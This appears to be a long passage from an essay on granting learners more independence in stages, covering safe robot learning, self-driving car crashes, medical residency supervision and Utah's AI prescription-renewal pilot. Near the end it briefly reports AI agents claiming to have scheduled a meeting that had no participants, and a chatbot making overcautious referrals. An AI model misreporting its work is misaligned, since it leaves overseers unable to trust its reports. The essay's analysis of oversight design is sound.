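New poses can cause a similar problem. The arm's effective mass depends on how its joints are bent and on the direction of the blow, so a formula that counts half the mass of the moving parts overestimates it in some poses and underestimates it in others. A robot that repeats one programmed movement uses only poses that an engineer has seen, but a robot that learns may find one in which it hits harder than the formula predicts. Zanella and colleagues describe how a controller can calculate the effective mass for each pose and adjust the speed. Engineers can also measure the blow directly. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes an arm set to stop when the outside torque on any of its seven joints exceeded 20 newton-metres, with a speed cap derived from the force and pressure measured in test collisions.

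### Hot soup, children and falls

The new edition of ISO 10218 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition, only an application can count as collaborative, and an application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot. For example, a robot arm that is otherwise safe can be dangerous when it holds a knife. A robot that learns a new task has therefore changed the assessed application, even if it stays within the same speed limit. The assessment should specify which tools, objects and areas the robot may use while it learns.

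ISO (2025) covers workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone near the robot is a working adult. It excludes healthcare, household use and service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid, and from the movement of a mobile platform carrying a robot arm. Even for factories, the contact limits are in an annex that gives guidance, not requirements.

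A kitchen robot that meets every contact limit could still scald someone by spilling boiling soup on them, even if the arm never touches them. The Mainz study measured healthy adults, so its results may not apply to children. An arm that would hit an adult's chest may also hit a child's face, where the 2016 specification allows only 65 newtons and makes no extra allowance for brief impacts. The calculation also leaves out falls, because it ends when the flesh is most compressed. Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot has energy left over at that moment, which can set the person moving. A frail patient could fall and break a hip after a push that wouldn't bruise a factory worker.

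A robot that learns in a home or hospital therefore needs further limits, one for each way it could hurt somebody. It might carry hot drinks only in closed containers, stay away from stairs and move very slowly near anyone who uses a walking frame. Such rules make the robot somewhat less useful, but they work even if it hasn't learned what a burn is.

### Staying where a safe way out exists

A robot with a cap on its force can still get into a situation it can't get out of, such as rolling down a ramp too fast to brake. To avoid this, engineers use a safe set, a collection of situations from which the robot is known to be able to stay out of danger. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) let a robot leave the set only if it has a plan that leads back. The plan has to work under every model of how the robot moves that the data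 haven't yet ruled out.

A drone that doesn't know how air currents will push it must at first stay far from obstacles, because it could drift into them under some of the descriptions of the currents that it hasn't yet ruled out. Each flight rules out more of these descriptions, so the drone can fly closer. It must always be able to return to the safe set, but it doesn't have to do so each time. Under the paper's assumptions, the drone stays safe with high probability and eventually flies almost as well as if it had known the air currents from the start.

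A learner of this kind can't discover every safe behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot knows it can pass a standing person on the left. Passing on the right may be just as safe and much quicker, but if the robot shifts its path a little at a time, it would have to drive through the person to get there. Prajapat and colleagues accept this restriction and promise good performance only among behaviours the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A human can supply the missing behaviour by demonstrating it.

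Wendl and colleagues' method hands control to a cautious policy before the expected harm can reach a limit. It does not need an explicit map of safe situations. The learner does most of its exploring in a model of the world built from its own data. A run in the model ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and from that point the learner is credited only with the reward that policy would probably have earned. The learner therefore favors actions that avoid a takeover and earn more than the cautious policy would. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its predictions are uncertain.

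Wendl and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled racing car. The controller set the steering and throttle 60 times a second and had to drive the car to a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the learner eventually earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward, and the measured harm stayed within the limit throughout learning. The result was similar when the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

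The car could hit tyres and still stay within the limit, because the limit applied to expected total harm over a run. The harm from a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre twice as fast counted four times as much. That is a sensible way to score damage to a toy car, but near people it would let a robot accept one hard knock in place of several light ones. The method should therefore operate under a cap on the severity of each contact. The test also differed from a street or ward because the tyres stayed still and every attempt began with a reset. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets, and limits on particular dangerous situations, as unsolved problems for their approach.

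### When the ground is slippery

Robots skid, and objects don't always move as expected. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this. Before the robot enters a new place, the method estimates whether the place is safe and whether the robot could slide somewhere dangerous on the way. The researchers compared it with an older method that learns which places are safe but assumes every movement goes as planned.

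In 425 simulated journeys across ground with hidden hazards, the older method led the robot into danger in 49.8% of journeys, compared with 6.8% for the new one. The new method also reached the goal more often, in 70.4% of journeys compared with 41.8%. In a further test of the new method, the robot became gradually less cautious whenever it ran out of places it classified as safe. Its success rate rose to 88.5%, and its rate of entering danger rose to 9.9%. That is about 77 more successful journeys and 13 more dangerous ones, or about six extra successes for each extra dangerous journey.

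Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a violation causes. Shinde and colleagues also simulated an arm that had to push through a row of similar-looking containers of different weights without tipping any of them by more than 18 degrees. Violations fell from 50.9% with the older method to 3.6%, and to none in 55 trials when the arm assumed more randomness. A 3.6% rate might be acceptable if the risk is spilled rice, but with a pan of hot oil, even 55 trials without a violation are too little evidence of safety, because a robot that fails 5% of the time has about a 6% chance of completing them all without a failure. A demonstration with a real arm and crisp tubes weighted with rocks also succeeded, but it covered only two arrangements.

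The researchers attribute the remaining violations on the simulated ground mainly to poor settings in the program that estimates danger. A robot in a new building has the same problem because nobody knows the right settings until the robot has gathered data there. The versions for continuous movement and for objects also don't guarantee a safe way back, so the robot can get stuck. Near people, a method like this can reduce the number of collisions, but something else has to make the remaining ones harmless.

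### Turning takeovers into training data

A human watching the robot can catch some of the errors these methods miss, and the robot can learn from each correction. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an operator watched a robot arm practise tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's circuit board. When the arm was about to fail, the operator steered it out of trouble with a hand controller and then let it continue. The system stored the arm's own attempts along with the operator's corrections, which it treated as examples of good behaviour, and learned from both.

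After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the arm succeeded almost every time. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as robots that only imitated people, and it worked 1.8 times as fast. The operator had to intervene less and less. The arm became faster than its teachers' examples because it learned from results as well as corrections. The tests took place in a laboratory, where only the operator was at risk.

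How a supervisor takes over affects what the robot learns. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that finish the task, because the robot can then overrate the clumsy start that led to the success. Short corrections that return control quickly work better. If the supervisor steps in only at the last moment, the robot gets many examples of recovering from an emergency but few of avoiding one.

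When a supervisor takes over from a robot less often, the robot may have improved, or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention. Supervisors should therefore use sensors to record near misses as well as counting takeovers, and have a second person review a sample of the periods in which nobody took over.

### The death in Tempe

Capping contact force isn't practical for cars. For a vehicle much heavier than a person, the formula for robot arms limits the speed of an impact to the chest to about 0.28 m/s, or 1 kilometre an hour, which is too slow for driving. A car that learns on public roads can therefore kill someone, and for years the main protection was a test driver who could take over.

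On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away, which left enough room to stop. But the designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path.

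The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

According to the NTSB, the crash probably happened because the test driver was distracted by a personal phone and didn't watch the road. The agency also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising test drivers weakly and lacking measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its cameras recorded what drivers were doing, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

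The software did not account for how people cross roads. Such errors are to be expected in a system still under development, and Uber put a driver in the car to keep them from causing harm. Uber therefore needed to check the driver's attention as carefully as it tested the brakes. This becomes more important as the system improves, because a driver who has watched the car drive well for weeks expects it to continue and is less alert than one who has to correct it every few minutes. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, began to monitor drivers in real time and left the manufacturer's emergency braking on. These measures protect bystanders, who, unlike the test driver, never agreed to take part.

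### Taking the supervisor out of the car

Companies usually remove the test driver in stages, starting with employees as passengers on a few well-mapped streets. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver for years, but its cars can contact remote staff about a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane. The staff provide information or suggest a path, and the car still does the driving.

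Remote staff can help a car that has stopped, but they can't react quickly enough when a child runs into the road. The car has to respond on its own, and a low speed helps limit injury if it hits someone, much as a force cap does for a robot arm. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to the company, the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6, which removes about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. The child had minor injuries.

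Even a fallback can do harm if the car misjudges what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Developers have to test a fallback in the situations that trigger it, including ones where somebody is under the car.

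The best figures so far favour removing the driver once a system is good enough. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for or with Waymo, but the differences are large. The distance is still too short to compare deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average fewer than one death over this distance. A company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better.

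A good average can also hide a specific error that every car in the fleet repeats. By early December 2025, Austin's school district had counted 19 times that school year when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, including some after the company had updated the software to prevent it. No child was hurt, but one could have been killed, and the cars could have learned the same lesson on a closed road, so this error fails the test for allowing errors. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children until it had fixed the problem, and the company declined. The request was reasonable because it applied only to the situation in which the cars had shown they needed supervision.

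## How medical residency supervises learners, and how well it works

Teaching hospitals restrict residents task by task, similar to how Austin's school district wanted to restrict Waymo's cars only around school buses. A resident may drain an abscess alone and, later that day, need an attending to guide every step of a gallbladder operation.

### Three levels of supervision

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes in the United States. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) define three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the attending physician is in the room for the key parts of the patient's care or watches live over a video link. Under indirect supervision, the attending is immediately available to advise or come and supervise directly, but isn't watching. Under oversight, the attending reviews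 the case and gives feedback afterwards. First-year residents have to start under direct supervision.

Each reduction in supervision makes it harder to protect the patient from a resident's mistakes. An attending who is watching can stop a mistake, one down the corridor can help only if somebody calls, and one who reads the notes the next morning can only try to repair the damage. ACGME therefore requires programmes to set guidelines on when residents must contact an attending, and every resident must know the limits of their authority. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), a proposed revision that would take effect in July 2028, would keep the three levels of supervision but require each programme to adopt a policy on which procedures need direct supervision and how it judges that a resident is ready for more independence.

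### One resident and one operation

A resident can be ready to work alone on one task and not on another, so a single level of supervision for all of a resident's work makes little sense. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate describes dividing the work into entrustable professional activities (EPAs), such as a lumbar puncture in a child or a meeting with a patient's family. For each EPA, the resident moves up a five-step scale: observing, acting under direct supervision, acting under indirect supervision, acting independently and supervising others.

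A formal entrustment is a recorded decision to let a learner do a particular task with less supervision. Supervisors also make such decisions informally every day, for one patient at a time. For formal decisions, ten Cate recommends combining several sources of information, such as short observations, colleagues' feedback and tests of knowledge and skill.

The American Board of Surgery's *Evaluation & Management of a Patient with Gallbladder Disease* uses a four-level scale to apply the idea to gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations. The surgeon has to clip and cut the small duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder. Cutting the main bile duct by mistake can injure the patient for life, so the surgeon first clears away tissue until certain which structure is which.

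A resident at the lowest level can point out the duct and artery with help and hold the camera with frequent reminders, while the attending explains and demonstrates. At the next level, direct supervision, she places clips with guidance and closes the skin by herself, but the attending helps throughout. Under indirect supervision, she can safely do a straightforward operation. The attending stands by at the table for harder cases and checks in on routine ones. A resident who is "practice ready" can change the plan when the anatomy is unusual and can guide a junior through a normal case, provided she recognises when to take over.

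Even then, the board excludes bile duct cancer and surgical injuries to the bile ducts from the activity, because they may need a specialist. A resident who discovers one during a routine operation therefore shouldn't assume that her entrustment covers it.

Many programmes have traditionally given residents more responsibility according to their year of training (Schnapp, Caretta-Weyer and colleagues, 2019, *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators*). National figures suggest that this is a poor guide. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of 9,966 surgical residents from 344 programmes. In gallbladder operations, 52.5% of third-year residents had an average rating of indirect supervision or better, so a programme that moved all of them to indirect supervision that year would have done so too early for almost half. Most residents reached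 this level in their second year for soft tissue infections, but not until their fourth for colon operations.

Such decisions can rest on few assessments. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* reports that surgical residents received an average of 11.5 assessments across all activities in the first year of the new system. Supervisors assessed gallbladder care 10,770 times nationwide but severe pancreatitis only 131 times. Programmes therefore have little evidence about some of the conditions in which mistakes are most dangerous.

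### How much rope to give

*The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) reviewed 13 publications and found five qualities that supervisors look for in residents: capability, integrity, reliability, humility and initiative. Humility, which includes recognising one's limits and asking for help, is especially important under indirect supervision, because the attending may hear of a problem only if the resident admits to having one. For much the same reason, the surgeons Bosk studied condemned residents more for keeping quiet about a problem than for clumsiness.

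Santen, Wolff and colleagues (2018), in *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, asked how much freedom attending physicians give residents. They held four group discussions, two with residents and two with attendings, at one American programme. Attendings said they gave less freedom when a patient was very ill, a procedure was risky or a family seemed likely to complain. They also considered the resident's year of training, past mistakes and performance with the current patient. A resident who gave a poor oral presentation of a case got closer supervision, while one who seemed confident got more freedom.

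Some of the other influences on supervision had nothing to do with the resident. On busy shifts, one attending gave trusted residents more freedom and gave distrusted ones a list of orders. Another supervised less closely when a good nurse was in the room, because the nurse would raise the alarm. One admitted that their own most recent missed diagnosis probably played "a huge role" in how closely they supervised. Residents described some attendings as constantly intrusive and others as "ghosts".

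These discussions show how doctors explain their decisions, but not how much each factor counts. Larger studies of surgery give better estimates. Atkinson and Smink report an analysis of more than 7,000 operations in which the resident's performance in that operation best predicted how much autonomy the surgeon allowed, followed by the surgeon's usual habits. Together with the resident's year of training and the difficulty of the case, these factors explained 54% of the variation in autonomy. It is reassuring that performance came first, but a resident's freedom still depends partly on which surgeon is on duty. A programme should therefore have several attendings judge each resident before making a formal decision.

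*Is the operative autonomy granted to a resident consistent with operative performance* (2018) compared residents' readiness to practise with their autonomy in 8,798 assessments by surgeons. In 80%, the resident was both ready and largely autonomous, or neither. In 13.8%, the resident had considerable autonomy without being ready, and in the remaining 6% or so, the surgeon gave little autonomy to a resident who was ready. The 13.8% aren't all failures of supervision, since a surgeon can give a resident considerable autonomy and still stand beside the table. But the same surgeon rated both performance and autonomy, and someone who has just let a resident operate may be inclined to rate the result well, so the true number of mismatches could be higher.

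Supervisors also seem to find the middle of the scale harder to use than the ends. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, doctors rated medical students' skills and said how far they trusted them. Students they trusted to work unsupervised nearly always had high ratings. But among students whose notes they wanted to check completely, 41% were also rated advanced or nearly advanced at writing notes. Such unnecessary checking protects patients but wastes the supervisor's time.

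### The July changeover

Every July, American teaching hospitals lose their most experienced residents and gain a new group of beginners. If supervision fully protected patients from beginners' mistakes, patients would do no worse in July than in June. Doctors have long suspected that patients do worse in July, a pattern they call the July effect.

Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in *July effect* (2011) and found mixed results. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *The July Effect*, written by members of the review team, reports that deaths rose by an average of 8% in the better studies. PulmCCM's *Beware the Ides of July* gives a range of 4% to 12% for the largest and best-designed studies. If 20 of every 1,000 patients normally die, an 8% rise means about 1.6 more deaths per 1,000. Young and colleagues concluded that mortality increases, but that the studies differed too much for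 a firm estimate of the risk.

Of 113 studies published by late 2019, 92 reported no July effect. That count is misleading because many of the studies were too small to detect the effect. Researchers would need about 125,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 21.6 deaths per 1,000. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, most of the studies also have serious weaknesses, such as poor comparison groups.

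Some very large studies also found no rise in deaths. AONL's *Study debunks 'July effect'* reports that, in 470,000 heart procedures, summer patients were no more likely to die than spring patients. The researchers pointed to the "direct and strict" supervision of new residents in heart surgery. Mathias (2015) reports that, among nearly 1.5 million emergency surgery patients, those treated in July and August had slightly lower odds of dying than those treated later in the year. But comparing seasons can hide a small July effect if patients are generally healthier in summer.

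Comparing teaching hospitals with other hospitals over the same months largely avoids this problem. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety from routinely collected electronic data* describes a study that did this with about a fifth of all US hospitals over five years and found longer stays and more deaths around the changeover. Another large study, based on death certificates, found a spike in fatal medication errors, but this is weaker evidence. According to *The July Effect That Wasn't*, a critical blog post by nickmark, most of these deaths were overdoses outside hospital, and overdoses become more common in hot weather.

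The July changeover most likely causes a small amount of harm, mainly to patients who need complicated care. *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* notes that the studies that found higher mortality include ones on high-risk heart attacks and complex heart surgery. Strict supervision may be why many other patients come to no measurable harm, but nobody has tested this by assigning new residents to different levels of supervision. The July effect also reflects more than inexperience, because whole teams break up at the same time and patients pass to doctors who don't know them.

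### When residents take part in operations

In neurosurgical operations involving junior residents, surgical complications occurred in 8.7% of cases in the first quarter of the training year and 6.9% in the last (Medical Xpress, 2015), or about 18 more patients with a complication per 1,000 in the first quarter. The researchers put the difference down to modest increases in blood transfusions and repeat operations, and found no clear evidence of more deaths or more harm overall.

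*Impact of Resident Participation in Surgical Operations on Postoperative Outcomes* (Kiran, Ahmed Ali and colleagues, 2012) compared 40,474 American operations that included a resident with 20,237 matched operations that didn't. About 0.2% of patients died in each group. Surgical complications occurred in 7.0% of operations with a resident and 6.2% of those without, a difference largely due to superficial wound infections. Operations with a resident averaged 122 minutes, compared with 97 for the others. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, as surgeons may keep the hardest parts of an operation for themselves. Even so, a resident's participation seems to make operations longer and lead to a few more treatable complications.

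These figures apply to residents with a surgeon nearby, so we can't use them to work out how many patients would have died if the residents had worked alone.

### Errors postponed until after training

Hospital statistics also miss the errors that doctors make after they finish residency. ten Cate and Favier (2022), in *Approaching Training-Practice Gaps After the Transition*, argue that closer supervision has made teaching hospitals safer but may have left new specialists less prepared. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* cites a 44% fall in the cases that urology residents complete autonomously. It also cites a survey in which directors of fellowships, the specialised training that follows residency, judged 66% of new fellows unready to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes. These findings fit Atkinson and Smink's argument that protecting trainees from errors may only postpone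 those errors.

Nobody knows how large this effect is. In *The do's, don't and don't knows of supporting transition to more independent practice* (2018), Yardley, Westerman and colleagues reviewed 70 articles and listed the best balance between trainees' independence and patients' safety as still unknown.

Young drivers provide better evidence that restrictions can postpone harm. American states first let them drive only with an adult, then alone but usually with a ban on late-night trips and a limit on young passengers, and finally with a full licence. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared states over more than 20 years. Under the strongest programmes, 16-year-olds had 26% fewer fatal crashes than under systems without the main restrictions, but 18-year-olds had 12% more. Across ages 16 to 19, the difference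 was 3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

One possible explanation is that some teenagers waited until 18, when many states no longer applied the restrictions, and then started driving without the supervised stage. The programmes helped the youngest drivers, partly because they drove less, but anyone who looked only at 16-year-olds would have overestimated the benefit. For the same reason, a hospital that tightens supervision should also follow its graduates through their first years of practice.

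### Which parts of the analogy hold for AI

A clinic can supervise an AI system in many of the same ways. It can approve the system for one task at a time, list what each approval doesn't cover, and specify when the system must call a person. It can also have several supervisors judge the system, so that one person's habits matter less. But the evidence that supervised beginners do little harm comes from human residents, who differ from AI systems in ways that affect which errors a supervisor can excuse.

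Because residents share a human range of abilities, an attending who has watched a resident remove a badly inflamed gallbladder can safely assume that she can write down a follow-up appointment. The same inference fails for AI systems. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested could operate a calendar service and still report scheduling a meeting that had no participants. The cues that attendings relied on in Santen and colleagues' study are also misleading, because a language model can present a case fluently and confidently when it is wrong. Supervisors therefore have to test easy cases as well as hard ones. If the system makes an error in a task that nobody tested, the supervisor is responsible and shouldn't excuse the error as ordinary inexperience.

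An attending usually knows more than the resident and can recognise a bad decision immediately. An AI system may be better than its supervisor at some parts of a task and much worse at others. If the supervisor can't tell which parts are which, watching the system doesn't work as direct supervision, and the clinic needs an independent check of the result.

Residents have a reason to be honest even when nobody is watching, because hospitals can sanction them and concealing a mistake can end a career. Engineers can retrain or withdraw an AI system, but it would be unwise to rely on that threat to make the system careful. Sanctions can still work on the companies and hospitals that deploy the system, since they respond to penalties. A supervisor should excuse an error the system repeats only after engineers have changed something and shown that the change works.

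Residents learn slowly and separately, so an attending's judgement from last week usually still holds. Even so, ten Cate and Favier recommend rechecking a doctor's entrustment in each new workplace and giving it an expiry date in case the doctor goes years without practising. An update can change every copy of an AI system overnight, so its permission should apply to a particular version.

When a clinic updates every copy of an AI system at once, its patients face something like a July in which every doctor is new. In a real July, when new trainees start, the attendings and most of the older residents stay. Young and colleagues suggested staggering trainees' start dates, according to Psychiatric News (2011). A clinic could similarly update a few copies first while the others keep running the old version.

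Speed also makes oversight a weaker form of supervision. An attending who reviews a resident's work every evening can correct a misunderstanding after perhaps ten patients, but by then an AI system could have repeated it with thousands. A mild error that is excusable in a resident may not be excusable in an AI system unless someone reviews its work often enough to stop the repetition. The clinic should judge an error's harm across all the cases it expects the system to handle before the next review.

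Patients will need today's residents as doctors, and programmes have a limited number of years to prepare them, which is a good reason to give residents independence before they are perfect. An AI system has no graduation date, so a hospital can keep it under direct supervision for as long as the evidence that it can work alone is weak. Having to start somewhere is therefore a much weaker excuse for an AI system than for a resident. It can justify small errors while a person is there to correct them, but it cannot justify letting the system work alone before it is ready.

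## Giving an AI system more independence in steps

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, with a plan to reduce doctors' checks on it in stages. The programme was the first of its kind that any American state had approved, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

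In Utah, only licensed professionals may normally prescribe. But the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The exemption lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the exemption's main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

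### What the chatbot may do

Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and her prescription has run out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets out how she can renew it. She proves her identity and photographs the old label or bottle, and the software searches a pharmacy database for any newer prescription. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies, or started other medicines. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If they conflict or her case is complicated, it must refer her to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

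The chatbot handles about 190 common drugs. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, however confident it is. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

The agreement reduces the doctors' checks in three phases, much as a hospital moves a resident from direct supervision towards oversight:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
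| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the 250 cases are a total or a number for each group of drugs. In the signed agreement, they were the first 250 patients in total. The state later amended it so that each group of drugs now moves to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office still has to approve each move.

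The amendment is a clear improvement. With 190 drugs, 250 cases come to little more than one per drug, so the chatbot could have earned independence with blood thinners mainly by renewing allergy tablets. But drugs in the same group can still differ in risk. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much riskier blood thinner. If the state uses those classes, the chatbot could earn independence with apixaban by renewing aspirin.

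Most of what Doctronic's AI learns comes through changes its engineers make. The agreement describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, and a Doctronic founder has talked about tuning it in response to doctors' reviews. Each tuned version needs to be approved again.

### The first five months

The state published results in May, while doctors were still approving every renewal in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

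| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Chatbot recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| – the first doctor agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| – the first or a second doctor agreed (97% of these) | 698 |
| Chatbot referred the patient to a doctor (28%) | 280 |
| – the doctor agreed with the referral (69% of these) | 193 |
| – the doctor considered it overcautious (31% of these) | 87 |

The first doctor didn't accept 65 recommendations, but these weren't necessarily dangerous. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor reviewed these cases and thought about two-thirds could go ahead.

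The 97% figure is biased in the chatbot's favor, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with it. Given how often the two doctors differed, a second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 approved renewals too. The rate of agreement with a single doctor, 91%, is a fairer measure. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

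A high agreement rate doesn't rule out errors caused by missing information, because the reviewers judged each case from what the chatbot had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the chatbot might wrongly recommend a renewal and the doctor might approve it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the pharmacy database lacks the test results, diagnoses and hospital notes in a full medical record, and that such history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It still recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free call with a doctor, on the grounds that a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot might help most, including the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider.

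The chatbot's caution is a sensible starting point, because a needless referral usually only delays the patient and takes up some of a doctor's time. The state called the caution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. If an adjustment turned 60 of the 87 overcautious referrals into renewals, but did the same to 5 of the 193 correct ones, then out of every 1,000 patients, five who needed a doctor would no longer see one. Engineers should therefore test a less cautious version on all the stored referrals, including those the doctors agreed with.

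The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But getting a pill sooner helps a patient only if it is still the right pill, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

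### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is more than a clerical task because it gives a doctor the chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect or new interaction, and that without this chance a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians raised similar concerns about renewals that no doctor approves at the time. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in a medical journal, adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check other things.

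The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

This was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, since having a doctor approve each renewal gives patients much of the protection the board wanted. It is a weaker answer to the board's main worry, the period when nobody approves renewals in advance. Then, the state was relying on the chatbot's questions, later checks by doctors and periodic visits.

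The state did act on some of the criticism. It set up regular meetings with a working group from the board and took the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital off the list. In its memorandum, it also proposed stricter rules for blood thinners such as apixaban. The chatbot would have to ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal, the first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. Officials could have had this advice before the launch if they had asked the board for it.

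### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a system that makes occasional errors will sometimes get through 250 cases without one. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

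$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 cases it gives 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. At 1.2%, the chatbot would make 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

We can also ask how likely the reviewers are to see an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases:

| Cases reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if none goes wrong | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 error appears at least once |
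|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The first two phases of the original Doctronic plan cover 1,250 cases combined. After those cases, there is still a 29% chance that nobody has seen the error.

After that, the doctors check only a sample, which makes rare errors harder to find. In 10,000 renewals, an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases happens about ten times. If the doctors check 10% of the renewals, they will find about one of the ten on average, and they have a 35% chance of finding none. If they check 5%, that chance rises to 60%.

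These calculations assume that later patients resemble the early ones and that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If reviewers recognise only half, the highest plausible rate of serious errors after 250 cases with none found doubles to 2.4%.

Reviewing more live cases is a slow way to find rare errors. Doctronic could instead give the chatbot 3,000 invented patients, each with a dangerous combination of drugs or a warning sign hidden in the conversation, and count how many it wrongly approves. Reviewers would still need to check real cases, because invented patients can't reveal dangers that nobody thought of. But they could concentrate on the drugs for which a mistake would be worst.

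### The newer pilots

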